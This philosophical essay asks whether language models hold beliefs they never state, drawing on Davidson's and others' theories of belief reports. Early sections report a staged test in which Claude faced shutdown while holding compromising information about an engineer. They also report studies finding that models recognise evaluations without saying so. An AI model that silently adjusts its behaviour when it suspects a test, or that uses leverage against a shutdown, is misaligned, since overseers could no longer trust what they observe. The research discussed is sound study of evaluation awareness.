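# Whether language models hold beliefs they never put into words

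## What an unstated belief would be, in a person and in a language model

An unstated belief is a belief that the believer has not expressed in any output. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a possible example in Claude, the company's large language model. In a staged test, Claude learned that an engineer planned to shut it down and had access to compromising information about the engineer. Claude did not blackmail the engineer and wrote nothing about a test, but a tool that turns the model's internal numbers into sentences produced the line "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

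The tool's line is some evidence that Claude believed it was being tested, though Anthropic warns that these explanations can be wrong and sometimes describe details that never appeared in the conversation. Even if the tool made no mistake, it would still be unclear whether believing this requires a model to have a certain internal state, to behave in a certain way, or to be such that it would have said so if asked. This problem comes up less often with people, because we can ask them and will mostly trust the answer.

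### Belief and what one believes

Philosophers use "belief" more broadly than people do in everyday speech. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) defines believing something as, roughly, taking it to be the case. This requires neither reflection nor doubt, so ordinary adults believe that they have heads.

What someone believes is a proposition, something that a sentence can express and that can be true or false. Different sentences can express the same proposition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* gives the example of Galileo, who believed that the earth moves and might have put it as "La terra si muove". An English speaker who agrees with Galileo has the same belief but would use a different sentence to express it. Belief is one of several propositional attitudes, the states of mind that relate someone to a proposition. Galileo could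 also have hoped, feared or supposed that the earth moves. A belief report, meaning a sentence of the form "S believes that p", can therefore be wrong about the believer, the attitude or the proposition.

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) explains why this matters for reading a model's internals. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active in a model, it could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even a complete proposition could be the content of a goal, a belief or a supposition. Likewise, internal activity connected with a "constructed scenario" in the blackmail test might reflect a settled judgement that the scene is staged, a suspicion, or a possibility that the model considered and dropped.

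Suspicion comes in degrees. Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence and express it as a probability from 0 to 1. Someone who thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed has a credence of 0.75 that it is open, and on the standard account should pay up to 75 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is. But high credence is not quite the same as belief. A person with one ticket in a large, fair lottery may put the chance of losing at 0.9999 and still treat the outcome as an open question. So even if we knew Claude's exact credence that the scene was a test, say 0.7, we could not tell from that alone whether Claude believed it.

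Beliefs also differ in whether they are active. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of Eve, who believes that birds are cute. While she watches a sparrow take a dust bath, the belief may be at the front of her mind, which makes it occurrent. The rest of the time it is dispositional, or "standing", meaning that she still holds it while thinking about something else.

*AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes Robert Stalnaker's 1984 definition of belief, which says that people believe that p if they are inclined to act in ways that would generally get them what they want if p and their other beliefs were true. By this definition, a driver who slows down for a bend because she takes it to be icy believes that it is icy, even if she never says so.

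### The parts of a model that could carry a belief

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in the text so far, it computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, and revises that list through a series of layers. It uses the output of the last layer to score every token that could come next. It outputs one of those tokens, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. These computations depend on the model's weights, which are numbers set during training that stay the same from one conversation to the next.

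Chalmers matches these parts to the two kinds of belief: activations would encode occurrent attitudes, and weights would encode dispositional ones. The belief that Paris is the capital of France would sit in the weights whether or not anyone had mentioned France, and the activations would carry it once the subject came up. (Some beliefs, which philosophers call tacit, may have no separate record anywhere.)

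Locating a model's unstated beliefs in its weights works well for general knowledge and less well for the blackmail test. The weights alone could hold the general belief that AI companies stage such tests, but not the belief that *this* conversation is one, because every conversation with a given version of Claude runs on the same weights. That particular belief has to come from the weights together with the text the model is processing. If it persists while Claude works on something else, it does so in that text and in the activations the model computes from it.

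Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, draw the corresponding distinction between a model, which is a set of weights, and an instance, which is the weights plus a particular text. They had two models reason about the same case several times, and after each stretch of reasoning they asked repeatedly for a probability. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which stretch of reasoning preceded them. One instance's answers still helped predict another's, though usually less well than that other instance's own answers did. It seems that instances of one model start from similar beliefs and can reason their way to different ones. A report that "Claude believed" something is therefore incomplete unless it is clear whether "Claude" means the model or one instance of it.

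Many models write out their reasoning before they give a final answer. Both are output, so a belief that appears in either counts as stated. Chalmers notes that the written reasoning often misdescribes why a model gave its answer, and he expects it to leave out important attitudes. The absence of a belief from the reasoning is therefore only weak evidence that the model lacks it.

### Three ways of never putting a belief into words

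Researchers who call a belief "unverbalised" may mean that nobody asked for it, that the believer left it out, or that no sentence expresses it. Different evidence would be relevant to each of these claims.

**Unasked beliefs.** An American who never travels may believe that there is at least one church in Nice and never have occasion to say so. Language models, if they have beliefs at all, seem to have many of this kind. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, asked Claude Opus 4.6 after an interaction whether it had been an evaluation. The model recognised tests 45.5% of the time when asked, but brought the subject up unprompted only 2.3% of the time. Its predecessor, Opus 4.5, recognised tests less often when asked (12.5%) but mentioned them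 unprompted more often (11.0%).

Smolin and Wilder's main experiment gives broader evidence that a question can bring out what a model has not volunteered. The cases were patients who might need screening for kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and social science experiments whose results the model had to predict. For each case, they collected 16 different answers and decisions from a model, then tested whether a single number, read as the model's credence, could predict the responses they had held back. The number predicted those responses well for highly capable models. In the best models, asking once for a probability recovered over 90% of that predictive performance.

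However, a later answer does not show what the model recognised earlier. Donnelly and colleagues point out that asking changes the model's input. A model might first consider that a conversation was a test when somebody asks about it, and the 45.5% may include such cases.

**Omitted beliefs.** A believer may also have the chance to state a belief but omit or deny it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong but keeps the opinion private. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found what may be a counterpart in six models with public weights. They built a probe, a small classifier that reads one property off a model's activations, to separate test questions from real users' messages. In every model, the probe did clearly better than chance at its best layer. The researchers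 then gave the models 1,000 prompts from an honesty benchmark, with written reasoning switched on where the model offered it. For each model, at least 93.9% of the outputs contained no sign that the model thought it was being tested. Prompts that the probe ranked as test-like were hardly more likely than others to draw a remark about testing.

These models may represent that they are being tested without mentioning it. But the probe might be responding to another difference between benchmark questions and chat, such as style. Heidari and colleagues found some evidence against this explanation. When they pushed activations towards the "test" side of the probe, several models produced more text about being in a test. Even so, the experiments measured what models wrote unprompted, so they don't show whether a model would deny the belief or readily state it if asked. The blackmail test, in which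 Claude made no remark, has the same limitation.

Anthropic's July 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* presents evidence that models can report and reason with a small set of their internal representations, but not with the much larger volume of processing outside it. A belief outside that set might go unstated even when someone asks about it directly, so an omission need not be concealment.

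**Inexpressible beliefs.** Chalmers allows for propositions that neither the believer's language nor ours can express. He also counts as attitudes some states whose contents are not built like sentences, such as a mouse's map-like representation of places, which can be right or wrong about where things are. Hypothetically, a language model might sort situations along a scale that runs across what people call "test", "rehearsal" and "story" but matches none of those words. The model could be right or wrong about where a conversation falls on that scale, and no English sentence would say exactly what it had got right or wrong.

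It is hard to find out whether models have such beliefs. In a 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet that Chalmers discusses, researchers used a tool with 34 million units to break activations down into simpler features, and just under half of the units seemed interpretable. The others might stand for things that have no name, or for nothing at all. A decoder, meaning any tool that turns an activation into words, would have trouble settling this, because for something with no name it could at best produce the nearest paraphrase.

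### What sincere assent shows

We usually learn what people believe by listening to them. In *A Puzzle about Belief*, Saul Kripke (1979) set out the rule behind this practice, the disquotation principle: if a normal speaker of English sincerely assents to "p" after reflection, that speaker believes that p. Requiring reflection rules out slips and confusions about words, and requiring sincerity rules out lying, acting and irony. Kripke also excluded sentences with indexicals, words such as "I" and "you" whose reference depends on who uses them, because someone who assents to "You are wonderful" need not believe that Kripke's reader is wonderful. He thought the principle was self-evident with these limits, although he derived a paradox from it and a similar principle about translation.

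The principle does not apply to a belief no one has asked about, because the speaker has not assented to anything. Kripke's stronger version looks more promising. It holds that a speaker who is not reticent believes that p if and only if he or she is disposed to assent to "p", and a disposition can exist before anyone triggers it. With a model, unlike a person, an experimenter can copy the conversation at a chosen point and ask the copy the question. A "yes" would show that the model was disposed to assent at that point, but not whether it already held the belief or formed it in response to the question. The difference matters because only a belief the model already held could explain what it did before anyone asked.

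Neither version of the principle covers beliefs that a speaker leaves out. Leaving something out is not assent, and the stronger version exempts reticent speakers, who keep a belief to themselves out of shyness, secrecy or tact. If a model believes p but denies it, the denial taken at face value is assent to "not p", and the principle would credit the model with the opposite of what it believes. Discounting the denial requires knowing that it was insincere, which usually means already knowing what the model believes. Sincerity is also harder to judge in a model than in a person. Kripke could exclude acting because it is usually clear when a person is acting, but *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a change of context easily modifies a model's beliefs, and that models readily treat the description of a situation as an instruction to play a role.

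As for an inexpressible belief, there is no sentence to put in place of "p".

Attributing an unstated belief to a fluent model is therefore much like attributing a belief to an animal that cannot speak. If someone claims that a dog believes its dinner is coming, the evidence is what the dog does and, in principle, what goes on in its brain. The evidence about Claude in the blackmail test was of the same two kinds. Claude did not blackmail the engineer, and a decoder rendered its activations as text that included the phrase "constructed scenario". Fluency makes some difference, because Claude has the vocabulary for a belief about tests and people can question it afterwards. But if Claude believed it was being tested, it did not say so at the time, and anyone who reports the belief has to choose words for it, as the decoder did.

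## What a belief report says when the believer has uttered nothing

Suppose someone asks a language model to correct an English letter. The model corrects it and adds a note on when to use "a" and "the", words that have no equivalent in Russian. It writes nothing about where the user comes from. A researcher studying the model's activations then says, "The model believes that the user is Russian."

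The last four words of that report are the researcher's own. The model never produced them, so nobody can check them against a transcript, as they could with "The model said that the user is Russian". Yet the report can be right or wrong, and changing "Russian" to "Polish" would make it a different report, even though Polish also has no articles. An account of belief reports should explain what the four words contribute and what must be true of the model for the report to be true.

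Much of the philosophical work on this problem began with reports of what someone said and later moved on to reports of what someone believes. The accounts are easier to follow in that order because a report of speech can at least be compared with an utterance.

### Truth theories

A German speaker knows a limited number of words but can understand sentences that nobody has used before. In *On Saying That*, the American philosopher Donald Davidson (1968) therefore held that any theory of a language should be a truth theory, a finite set of axioms from which one can derive, for every sentence of the language, the conditions under which it is true. The logician Alfred Tarski had shown how to construct one for formal languages, and Davidson wanted to do the same for languages like English.

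The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* gives a miniature example, a theory in English for a scrap of German. Slightly simplified, it has two axioms about words:

1. "Schnee" refers to snow.
2. "x ist weiss" is true of an object if and only if the object is white.

It also needs a rule for combining them. Putting a name in place of "x" makes a sentence, and that sentence is true if and only if the rest of it is true of whatever the name refers to. So "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if "x ist weiss" is true of what "Schnee" refers to. The axiom for "Schnee" tells us that this is snow, and the axiom for "x ist weiss" tells us what it takes for that phrase to be true of snow. The result is a truth condition:

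"Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white.

This looks too obvious to need deriving only because the reader already understands the English half. Adding axioms for "Gras" and "x ist grün" would extend the theory to four sentences. Adding a rule for "und", under which a compound sentence is true if and only if both halves are true, would extend it to infinitely many.

Truth conditions also help to explain how we learn what speakers believe. In *You Can Say That Again*, Lepore and Loewer (1989) imagine an Italian, Andrea, who says "Il gatto siede dietro al forno." A listener who speaks Italian knows that this is true if and only if the cat sits behind the oven, and knows that Andrea knows this too. If Andrea is sincere, he believes that what he said is true. So he almost certainly believes that the cat sits behind the oven, and the listener can report that belief in English. The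 researcher cannot infer a belief about the user's nationality this way, because the model has said nothing about it.

### Why "believes that" is hard to fit in

A belief report is a sentence of English, so a truth theory for English has to cover it. This is difficult when two expressions stand for the same thing. Larson and Ludlow (1993) use the example of Judy Garland, whose original name was Frances Gumm. If Judy Garland sang "Somewhere Over the Rainbow", then so did Frances Gumm. But a fan can believe that Judy Garland sang it without believing that Frances Gumm did.

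The same goes for the model. Suppose the user is the night pharmacist at a hospital in Leeds, and the model has no information about her job. "The model believes that the user is Russian" may be true while "The model believes that the night pharmacist is Russian" is false, although both reports are about the same woman. In a theory like the miniature one, an axiom only pairs a name with what it refers to. Such a theory would pair "the user" and "the night pharmacist" with the same woman, so it would give both reports the same verdict and get one of them wrong.

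Predicates cause this too. An inferior planet is one that orbits closer to the Sun than the Earth does, so "is an inferior planet" is true of exactly the same things as "is identical with Venus or with Mercury". Davidson points out that swapping one phrase for the other can still turn a true report of what someone said into a false one.

One way to stop the swaps is to treat "believes-that-the-user-is-Russian" as a single predicate, with no more meaningful parts than "sleeps". The philosopher W. V. Quine found this option as appealing as any. But almost any sentence can follow "believes that", so English would contain infinitely many of these predicates, each with its own axiom, and nobody could learn them all. A truth theory therefore has to treat the words after "that" as structured, and that structure seems to allow the swaps.

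Another option is to read invisible quotation marks into the report, so that it names a sentence. Davidson thought this was close to right but saw two problems. First, the same sounds can be a sentence in two languages. "Empedokles liebt" is German for "Empedocles loves", but to an English ear it sounds like "Empedocles leaped". The report would therefore have to specify a language. Second, putting words in quotation marks mentions them without using them. Someone who merely spells out the sentence "The Earth moves" has not said anything about the Earth, and so has not said what Galileo said.

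Davidson rejected the seemingly simpler view that a clause like "that the user is Russian" refers to a proposition. He conceded that a theory along these lines could meet his formal requirements, but he doubted that there is always one proposition that a speaker has expressed. The reasons for his doubt come up again below, in the comparison between beliefs and temperatures.

### Davidson's two sentences

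Davidson's own solution, known as the paratactic analysis, splits the report in two. (Parataxis is the placing of sentences side by side without joining them.) He reached it in steps:

1. Galileo utters "Eppur si muove", and a reporter utters "The Earth moves." The two utterances have the same content, which makes Galileo and the reporter what Davidson calls samesayers.
2. The reporter can point this out: "The Earth moves. Some utterance of Galileo's and my last utterance make us samesayers."
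3. The second sentence is long-winded, so the reporter shortens it: "The Earth moves. Galileo said that." Here "that" works as it does when someone points at a car and says "I want that", except that it points at an utterance.
4. The reporter changes the order, so that listeners know what the words are for before they hear them: "Galileo said that. The Earth moves."
5. Dropping the full stop and the capital letter gives the ordinary report, "Galileo said that the Earth moves."

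The truth condition follows from the second step. "Galileo said that" is true if and only if some utterance of Galileo's, together with the reporter's next utterance, makes the two of them samesayers. The sentence refers to the words "The Earth moves" but does not contain them.

This explains why swapping names can change whether a report is true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the Earth as the planet on which Davidson was born in 1917. If the reporter replaces "the Earth" with that description, the second utterance is still about the Earth and still true. But "that" now refers to a different utterance, which matches nothing Galileo said, since he died nearly three hundred years before Davidson was born. This breaks no rule about names, because the swap was made in the second utterance and only the first changed from true to false.

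The analysis also lets words keep their usual meanings. Davidson found it "plainly incredible" that "the Earth" should refer to something other than the Earth merely because "Galileo said that" comes before it. And since "that" refers to something, the report implies that Galileo said something, an inference Quine's long predicates did not allow. The analysis also has some historical support, since the Oxford English Dictionary traces this use of "that" to sentences such as "He once lived here: we all know that."

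The account now depends almost entirely on samesaying. Two utterances do not match merely because both are true. If they did, "Snow is white" would be a fair report of someone who had said that grass is green. Davidson does not analyse the relation, which he treats as part of what any competent speaker grasps. Lepore and Loewer offer a working standard rather than a definition. The reporter's utterance should convey what a listener could have learned from the original by knowing its truth conditions and a few facts about its setting, such as who was speaking. They doubt that anyone will define samesaying in other terms.

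### No utterance to match

The obvious extension to belief is "Galileo believed that. The Earth moves." The grammar carries over from the case of saying, but the truth condition doesn't, because it mentions an utterance of Galileo's, and people have many beliefs that they never utter.

If the condition is left unchanged, every report of an unstated belief is false. The model would not believe that the user is Russian, because none of its outputs has the same content as the researcher's sentence "The user is Russian". A driver who silently brakes for a bend would not believe that the bend is icy either.

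Perhaps believing relates the believer directly to the reporter's utterance, so the believer need not have uttered anything. When a researcher reports a model's belief, the report supplies that utterance. But the belief, if the model has one, did not begin when the researcher spoke, and it would exist even if nobody had ever reported it. The philosopher Stephen Schiffer made this objection in 1987, in a passage that Lepore and Loewer quote. If Galileo said something, then an utterance with the right content exists, namely his own, but he could have believed something without anyone ever producing such an utterance. Schiffer thought that the only solution was to relate believers to *kinds* of utterance, which would bring back the abstract objects that Davidson had hoped to avoid.

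### A state with the same content

Lepore and Loewer thought that there was another way out. In their version, what matches the reporter's words is not an utterance but a state of the believer, such as a particular pattern of neurons firing. "Galileo believes that the Earth moves" is true if and only if there is some state s such that s is one of Galileo's belief states and s samesays the reporter's utterance. In symbols, with B for "has as a belief state" and SS for "samesays":

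∃s (B(Galileo, s) & SS(s, that)). The Earth moves.

This answers Schiffer's objection. "Galileo believes something" now requires only that Galileo has a belief state, whether or not anyone has put its content into words. The formula also separates the attitude from its content, so if we replace B with a predicate for states of desire, we get a report of what Galileo wants.

For the researcher's report to be true on this account, the model must have an internal state, presumably a pattern in its activations, that is a belief and has the same content as "The user is Russian". Lepore and Loewer do not say what would make a state a belief or give it that content. They call the assumption that belief states and utterances can samesay each other "untendentious". Few would object to this assumption about people. But Lepore and Loewer's standard for samesaying concerned what a listener could learn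 by understanding two utterances, and an activation is not an utterance. It is disputed whether a model's activations have contents that can match a sentence's, so we cannot simply assume that they do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the nature of belief states a problem for the philosophy of mind rather than the philosophy of language. That seems right, but it means that the analysis of the report does not address the hardest part of the researcher's claim, which is that the model has a belief with this content.

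The account may also be too strict. Suppose the model's only relevant state has the content that the user is a Russian engineer. This content differs from "The user is Russian" because it includes an occupation, but the researcher's report still seems true. Tancredi and Sharvit (2022), in *Belief or consequences*, argue that the proposition in a belief report need only be inferable from one of the subject's beliefs. This would make the report true and leave room for tacit beliefs, which have no state of their own. But such an account needs some limit on the inferences. Otherwise, anyone who believed the axioms of arithmetic would believe everything that follows from them, including theorems nobody has proved yet.

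### An utterance the believer might have made

Davidson later considered replacing the missing utterance with a possible one. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's formulation, Galileo believes that the Earth moves if, were he to say something with the same content as the reporter's next utterance, he "would be honestly speaking his mind".

A cruder version of this idea, close to Kripke's stronger principle, is that people believe what they would say if asked. Like that principle, it fails for a believer who would lie. It also doesn't help us work out what a dog believes, because a dog that could answer questions would be so different from real dogs that its answers would be poor evidence about them.

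Davidson's wording handles the liar better. The test is whether the model would be speaking honestly if it said that the user is Russian, regardless of what it would actually say if asked. But to say something honestly is, more or less, to say it while believing it, so we need to know what the model believes before we can apply the test.

The test can also give the wrong answer. Suppose the model has no opinion about the user's nationality. The most likely way for it to end up saying "You are Russian" is that the user mentions it first, in which case the model would be speaking honestly. So the conditional is true, even though the model doesn't actually believe the user is Russian.

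The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions another drawback from Davidson's point of view. This analysis puts a claim about what *would* happen into the truth conditions, and he wanted to keep such claims out of them.

### Sentences used like numbers on a scale

On all these proposals, the reporter's sentence resembles or repeats something of the believer's. Davidson's 1989 essay *What Is Present to the Mind?* argues against looking for any such thing. When we say that a room is at 20 degrees Celsius, we relate the room to the number 20. The number is not in the room and affects nothing there. We use it to pick out one of the room's many possible thermal states. Davidson proposed that we use sentences in a similar way to pick out the states of believers, so the sentence does not need to be anywhere in the believer's mind. *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (Davidson 2001), the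 collection that reprints the essay, denies more generally that thinking involves "objects before the mind".

Numbers work as measurements because relations between numbers can mirror relations between things. A heavier object gets a larger number of kilograms, and two objects weighed together get the sum of their separate numbers. Sentences are also related to one another. "The user is Russian" contradicts "The user is not Russian" and makes "The user can read Cyrillic" more probable. For sentences to describe beliefs in the way numbers describe weights, the believer's states must stand in corresponding relations. A model in the state we describe as "The user is Russian" should tend to treat it as likely that the user can read Cyrillic, and treat evidence to the contrary as unlikely.

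Not every feature of the numbers we use to measure something corresponds to a feature of the thing itself. The number 40 is twice 20, but a room at 40 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as a room at 20. The same applies to the sentences we use to report a model's beliefs, including those a tool produces from the model's activations. "The user is Russian" is an English sentence with four words, a subject and a predicate, but this doesn't show that the model's state has four parts, a grammar, or any connection with English in particular.

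Different scales can also be equally good. A room at 20 degrees Celsius is at 68 degrees Fahrenheit, and neither number is its real temperature to the exclusion of the other. Davidson thought something similar holds for reports of what people say and believe. In *On Saying That*, he imagines a speaker who says there is a hippopotamus in the refrigerator, then adds that it is roundish and has a wrinkled skin, and that he squeezes two or three for breakfast. The speaker probably means an orange. But if he had said only one or two odd things about hippopotamuses, we could report either that he uses the word as we do and has some strange beliefs, or that he has ordinary beliefs and uses the word differently. Davidson thought that beyond a certain point nothing decides between these reports, even in principle. He did not want propositions in his theory because, if each utterance expressed exactly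 one, there would always be a right answer.

*Measuring the Mental*, which defends the comparison with temperature scales, argues that this looseness is not just a shortage of evidence. More readings would indeed not settle the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit, but the comparison makes our understanding of beliefs seem better than it is. We know exactly which differences between the two scales are conventional because a simple formula converts any Celsius reading to Fahrenheit, and nobody has such a formula for converting one interpretation of a speaker into another.

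Philosophers disagree about how much follows from comparing belief reports to measurement reports. According to Davies, in *Davidson, indeterminacy, and measurement*, the comparison conflicts with the view that a belief is a relation between a thinker and an object that has a truth value, but it is compatible with a relational account of belief *reports*. The report "The room is at 20 degrees" relates a room to a number, even though being warm is not a relation to a number.

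In *The Measure of Mind*, Robert Matthews bases a full account of the attitudes on the comparison. He attacks the view that a person who believes something must have an explicit inner representation of it that helps to produce thought and behaviour. According to his Rutgers profile, *Robert Matthews*, he combines this account of the reports with a dispositionalist account of the attitudes themselves, on which believing something is being disposed to act, think and respond in certain ways. Lepore and Loewer thought it "relatively uncontroversial" that anyone who believes that p is in a particular brain state with the content that p, but this is false if Matthews is right.

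We know from physics what a thermometer measures, but we need a theory of belief to know what a belief report measures. The comparison doesn't provide one, so Matthews has to add his account of dispositions separately.

### Sentences as the reporter understands them

Kirk Ludwig and Greg Ray (1998), in *Semantics for Opaque Contexts*, keep much of Davidson's approach but replace the utterance with a sentence. Their clause for belief comes to this:

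When a speaker says "Galileo believes that the Earth moves", the report is true if and only if Galileo stands in the belief relation to the sentence "The Earth moves", as the speaker understands that sentence at the time.

Sententialism is the view that "that p" refers to a sentence, and a report that works this way is called sentence-relative. Galileo can stand in the belief relation to an English sentence without knowing any English, as long as he has a belief with the content that the sentence has for the reporter. Mentioning a speaker S and a time removes the worry about "Empedokles liebt", because S understands those sounds in only one of the two ways. It also settles what "I" and "now" refer to. Alonzo Church raised a separate difficulty, arguing that any report about an English sentence would go wrong in translation.

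A sentence in this sense is a type, something that many people can utter or that nobody ever has. The account therefore does not require anyone to have spoken, so Schiffer's objection about missing utterances does not apply. The account also gives the right result for the swaps, because "The user is Russian" and "The night pharmacist is Russian" are different sentences, and the model can stand in the belief relation to one but not the other. The clause does not cover beliefs that no English sentence expresses, but an account of English reports does not need to.

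Larson and Ludlow relate the believer to an interpreted logical form, which is roughly the grammatical structure of the sentence with each part attached to the thing it stands for. For "Judy Garland sang", the subject part contains both the name "Judy Garland" and the person. "Frances Gumm sang" contains the same person but a different name, so its interpreted logical form is different, and a fan can believe one without believing the other. Because the form includes the person as well as the name, the account also distinguishes beliefs about two people who are both called Judy Garland.

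This account works well for fans, who know some names and not others. It is less clear how it applies to a belief that has never been put into words. The researcher could have called the same woman "the user", "the person typing" or "the author of the letter", and each phrase would give the report a different form. If the model had talked about her, its choice of words might have shown which form fit best. Its activations might also favour one form, but they might equally well fit all three. In that case, the account distinguishes between reports even though nothing in the model corresponds to the differences.

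### The report about the model, account by account

The table gives the condition that each account puts on the researcher's report.

| Account | "The model believes that the user is Russian" is true if and only if | Must the model speak? |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's clause for "said", carried over to belief | some utterance of the model's has the same content as the researcher's utterance of "The user is Russian" | Yes |
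| Lepore and Loewer | some state of the model is a belief and has the same content as that utterance | No |
| Possible utterance | the model would be honest if it said something with that content | It must be able to |
| Measurement | the model is in the state that "The user is Russian" picks out | No |
| Ludwig and Ray | the model stands in the belief relation to "The user is Russian", as the researcher understands it at the time | No |
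| Larson and Ludlow | the model stands in the belief relation to the structure of that sentence, with each part joined to what it stands for | No |

Some of these differences would matter in practice. Suppose the researcher finds no single activation pattern with the content that the user is Russian, but the model explains English articles, avoids idioms and guesses that the user reads Cyrillic. It would stop doing this if it learned that she was from Lisbon. Matthews can accept that the model believes she is Russian, because it has the right dispositions. Lepore and Loewer cannot, unless they count a large and scattered collection of activity as one state.

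Now suppose, conversely, that a probe can read "Russian" off the model's activations with great accuracy, but nothing the model does or would do depends on what the probe reads. The measurement account, at least in Matthews's version, gives no reason to call this a belief. For Lepore and Loewer, the answer depends on whether the activation is a *belief* state, a notion they use in their formula without explaining it. Ludwig and Ray likewise use the belief relation in their clause without saying what it takes to stand in it. So a researcher could fully accept either of these last two accounts and still not know what to look for.

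### Knowing that a report is true without knowing what is believed

Schiffer also objects to any account on which "that the user is Russian" refers to a sentence or an utterance. Suppose a colleague of the researcher's, who reads no English, sees the sentence "The user is Russian" on a screen. Someone she trusts tells her, in her own language, that the model stands in the belief relation to that sentence as the researcher understands it. On such an account, she now knows the fact that the report states. But she has no idea what the model believes, whereas anyone who knows that the model believes that the user is Russian knows what it believes. So, Schiffer argues, the report must state something more than a relation to a sentence.

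Tsohatzidis (2015), in *Truth Ascriptions, Falsity Ascriptions, and the Paratactic Analysis of Indirect Discourse*, makes a closely related point against Davidson. You can say that two objects have the same colour without saying what colour they are. If someone points to a Finnish utterance and a Turkish one and says that they have the same content, you won't learn what either means unless you know one of the languages. Similarly, you can say that Galileo's utterance matches this one without saying what Galileo's utterance meant.

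Tsohatzidis uses this to argue that the paratactic analysis cannot account for some very simple reasoning. If Galileo said that the Earth moves, and the Earth moves, then Galileo said something true. In Davidson's version, the first premise is that Galileo made an utterance that matches the one "that" points to, and the second is that the Earth moves. It doesn't follow that Galileo spoke truly, because neither premise connects the utterance "that" points to with the Earth. Lepore and Loewer had already replied to arguments of this kind by adding the premise that this utterance is true if and only if the Earth moves. They think the reasoning looks valid without the added premise because anyone who understands the words already knows it. Tsohatzidis would say that the reasoning *is* valid without it, and that recognising this is part of understanding what truth is. The objection seems stronger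 than the reply, which explains why we never notice the extra step, because most people would be surprised to hear that there was one.

Lepore and Loewer are more persuasive when they question whether knowing that a report is true always brings understanding. They describe someone who wanders into a physics lecture and afterwards reports, "He said that he and his colleagues conducted three tests of Bell's inequalities." This person may know that the report is true yet have no idea what Bell's inequalities are. Still, he understands more than the colleague who reads no English, because he knows that the physicist was talking about three tests. The example shows that someone can give a correct report with only partial understanding, but it doesn't show that he could do so with none.

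Ludwig replies in *Propositions and Higher-Order Attitude Attributions* (2013) that propositions do not solve the problem either. Suppose the clause "that the user is Russian" refers to a proposition. The colleague might also call that proposition "the proposition that the sentence on the screen expresses", or simply "Bob". If someone then tells her that the model believes Bob, she knows which proposition the model stands in the belief relation to, but not what the model believes.

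The defender of propositions will answer that "that the user is Russian" is not like the name "Bob", because understanding it requires understanding the sentence inside it, and whoever understands that sentence knows what the model believes. A sententialist can give the same answer. On the sententialist's view, the words after "that" refer to a sentence, and to understand the report one has to understand that sentence as well as identify it. We learn what the model believes because we understand the words, whether they refer to a sentence or to a proposition. Schiffer's objection therefore gives no reason to prefer propositions, although it does show that understanding a report takes more than knowing its truth condition.

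People who study models could plausibly find themselves in the colleague's position. A researcher might have good evidence that two activations have the same content without knowing what that content is, or might trust a decoder whose output is in a language she cannot read. She could then know that the model has a certain belief, and even recognise it when it recurs, without being able to report it with understanding.

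So a belief report requires the reporter to find a sentence and the audience to understand it. Apart from Davidson's original clause and the possible-utterance version, none of these accounts requires the believer to speak, or even to be able to. Davidson did think that creatures without language have no beliefs, but his reasons concern what it takes to be a believer, not how belief reports work.

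## Whether only speakers can have beliefs

Davidson argued in *Thought and Talk* (1975) and *Rational Animals* (1982) that creatures without language cannot have beliefs. If he was right, a dog cannot believe that its dinner is coming. A language model produces sentences, but if it doesn't mean anything by them, it isn't a speaker either, and Davidson's argument would rule out its beliefs too.

Davidson set a high standard for having a language, which Roskies describes in *Davidson on Believers* as being able to speak, express one's thoughts, and understand what others say and think. Hardly anyone claims that animals can do all of this, so the dispute is mostly about why having beliefs would require it.

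### The dog at the wrong tree

The philosopher Norman Malcolm told a story to show that dogs think, and Davidson repeats it in *Rational Animals*. A dog chases a cat, which runs towards an oak but swerves and climbs a nearby maple. The dog doesn't notice and paws at the trunk of the oak. Most of us would say that the dog believes the cat went up the oak.

One of Davidson's objections starts from the fact that swapping one description of a thing for another can make a true belief report false. Suppose the oak is also the oldest tree in the garden.

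1. Believing that the cat went up the oak is different from believing that it went up the oldest tree in the garden.
2. Only speech could show which of these a creature believes.
3. The dog does not speak, so we have no good reason to attribute either belief to it.

Roskies replies that this doesn't show that believers need language, because even if sentences can distinguish between similar beliefs, something else might too. Jerry Fodor, for example, held that creatures think in an inner language, which they could have without speaking or understanding any public one.

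Evidence other than speech can probably help us choose between descriptions, too. Danón (2016) argues in *Opacidad referencial y atribución intencional a animales sin lenguaje* that we can know at least partly what an animal without language thinks. This seems right about Malcolm's dog. If it would have run to whichever tree the cat was heading for, young or old, then "the tree the cat ran to" describes its belief better than "the oldest tree in the garden". Further tests could rule out many other descriptions, though they might never leave us with a single English phrase.

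A report of a person's belief can explain their behavior even if it includes details the person doesn't know. Starzak and Newen, in *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, borrow the example of Davy, who comes home crying after his first day at school. His mother says that Davy thinks the new Mexican teacher is too strict. Davy may not know that the teacher is Mexican, but the report still explains why he is crying.

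Reports like this are called transparent because they identify whom or what a belief is about without claiming to capture how the believer thinks of it. David Armstrong suggested in 1973 that all our reports of animals' beliefs are transparent, and that psychologists might one day discover the exact contents of those beliefs. Stich (1979) replied in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?* that no amount of research would help, because the difficulty lies in how we assign content to beliefs.

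### The web of beliefs

Davidson's other objection to Malcolm concerns the beliefs that a believer must already have:

1. A belief is about trees only if the believer has many other beliefs about trees, most of them true.
2. Without speech, nothing would show that a creature has all these other beliefs.
3. So we have no good reason to think that the dog has any belief about a tree.

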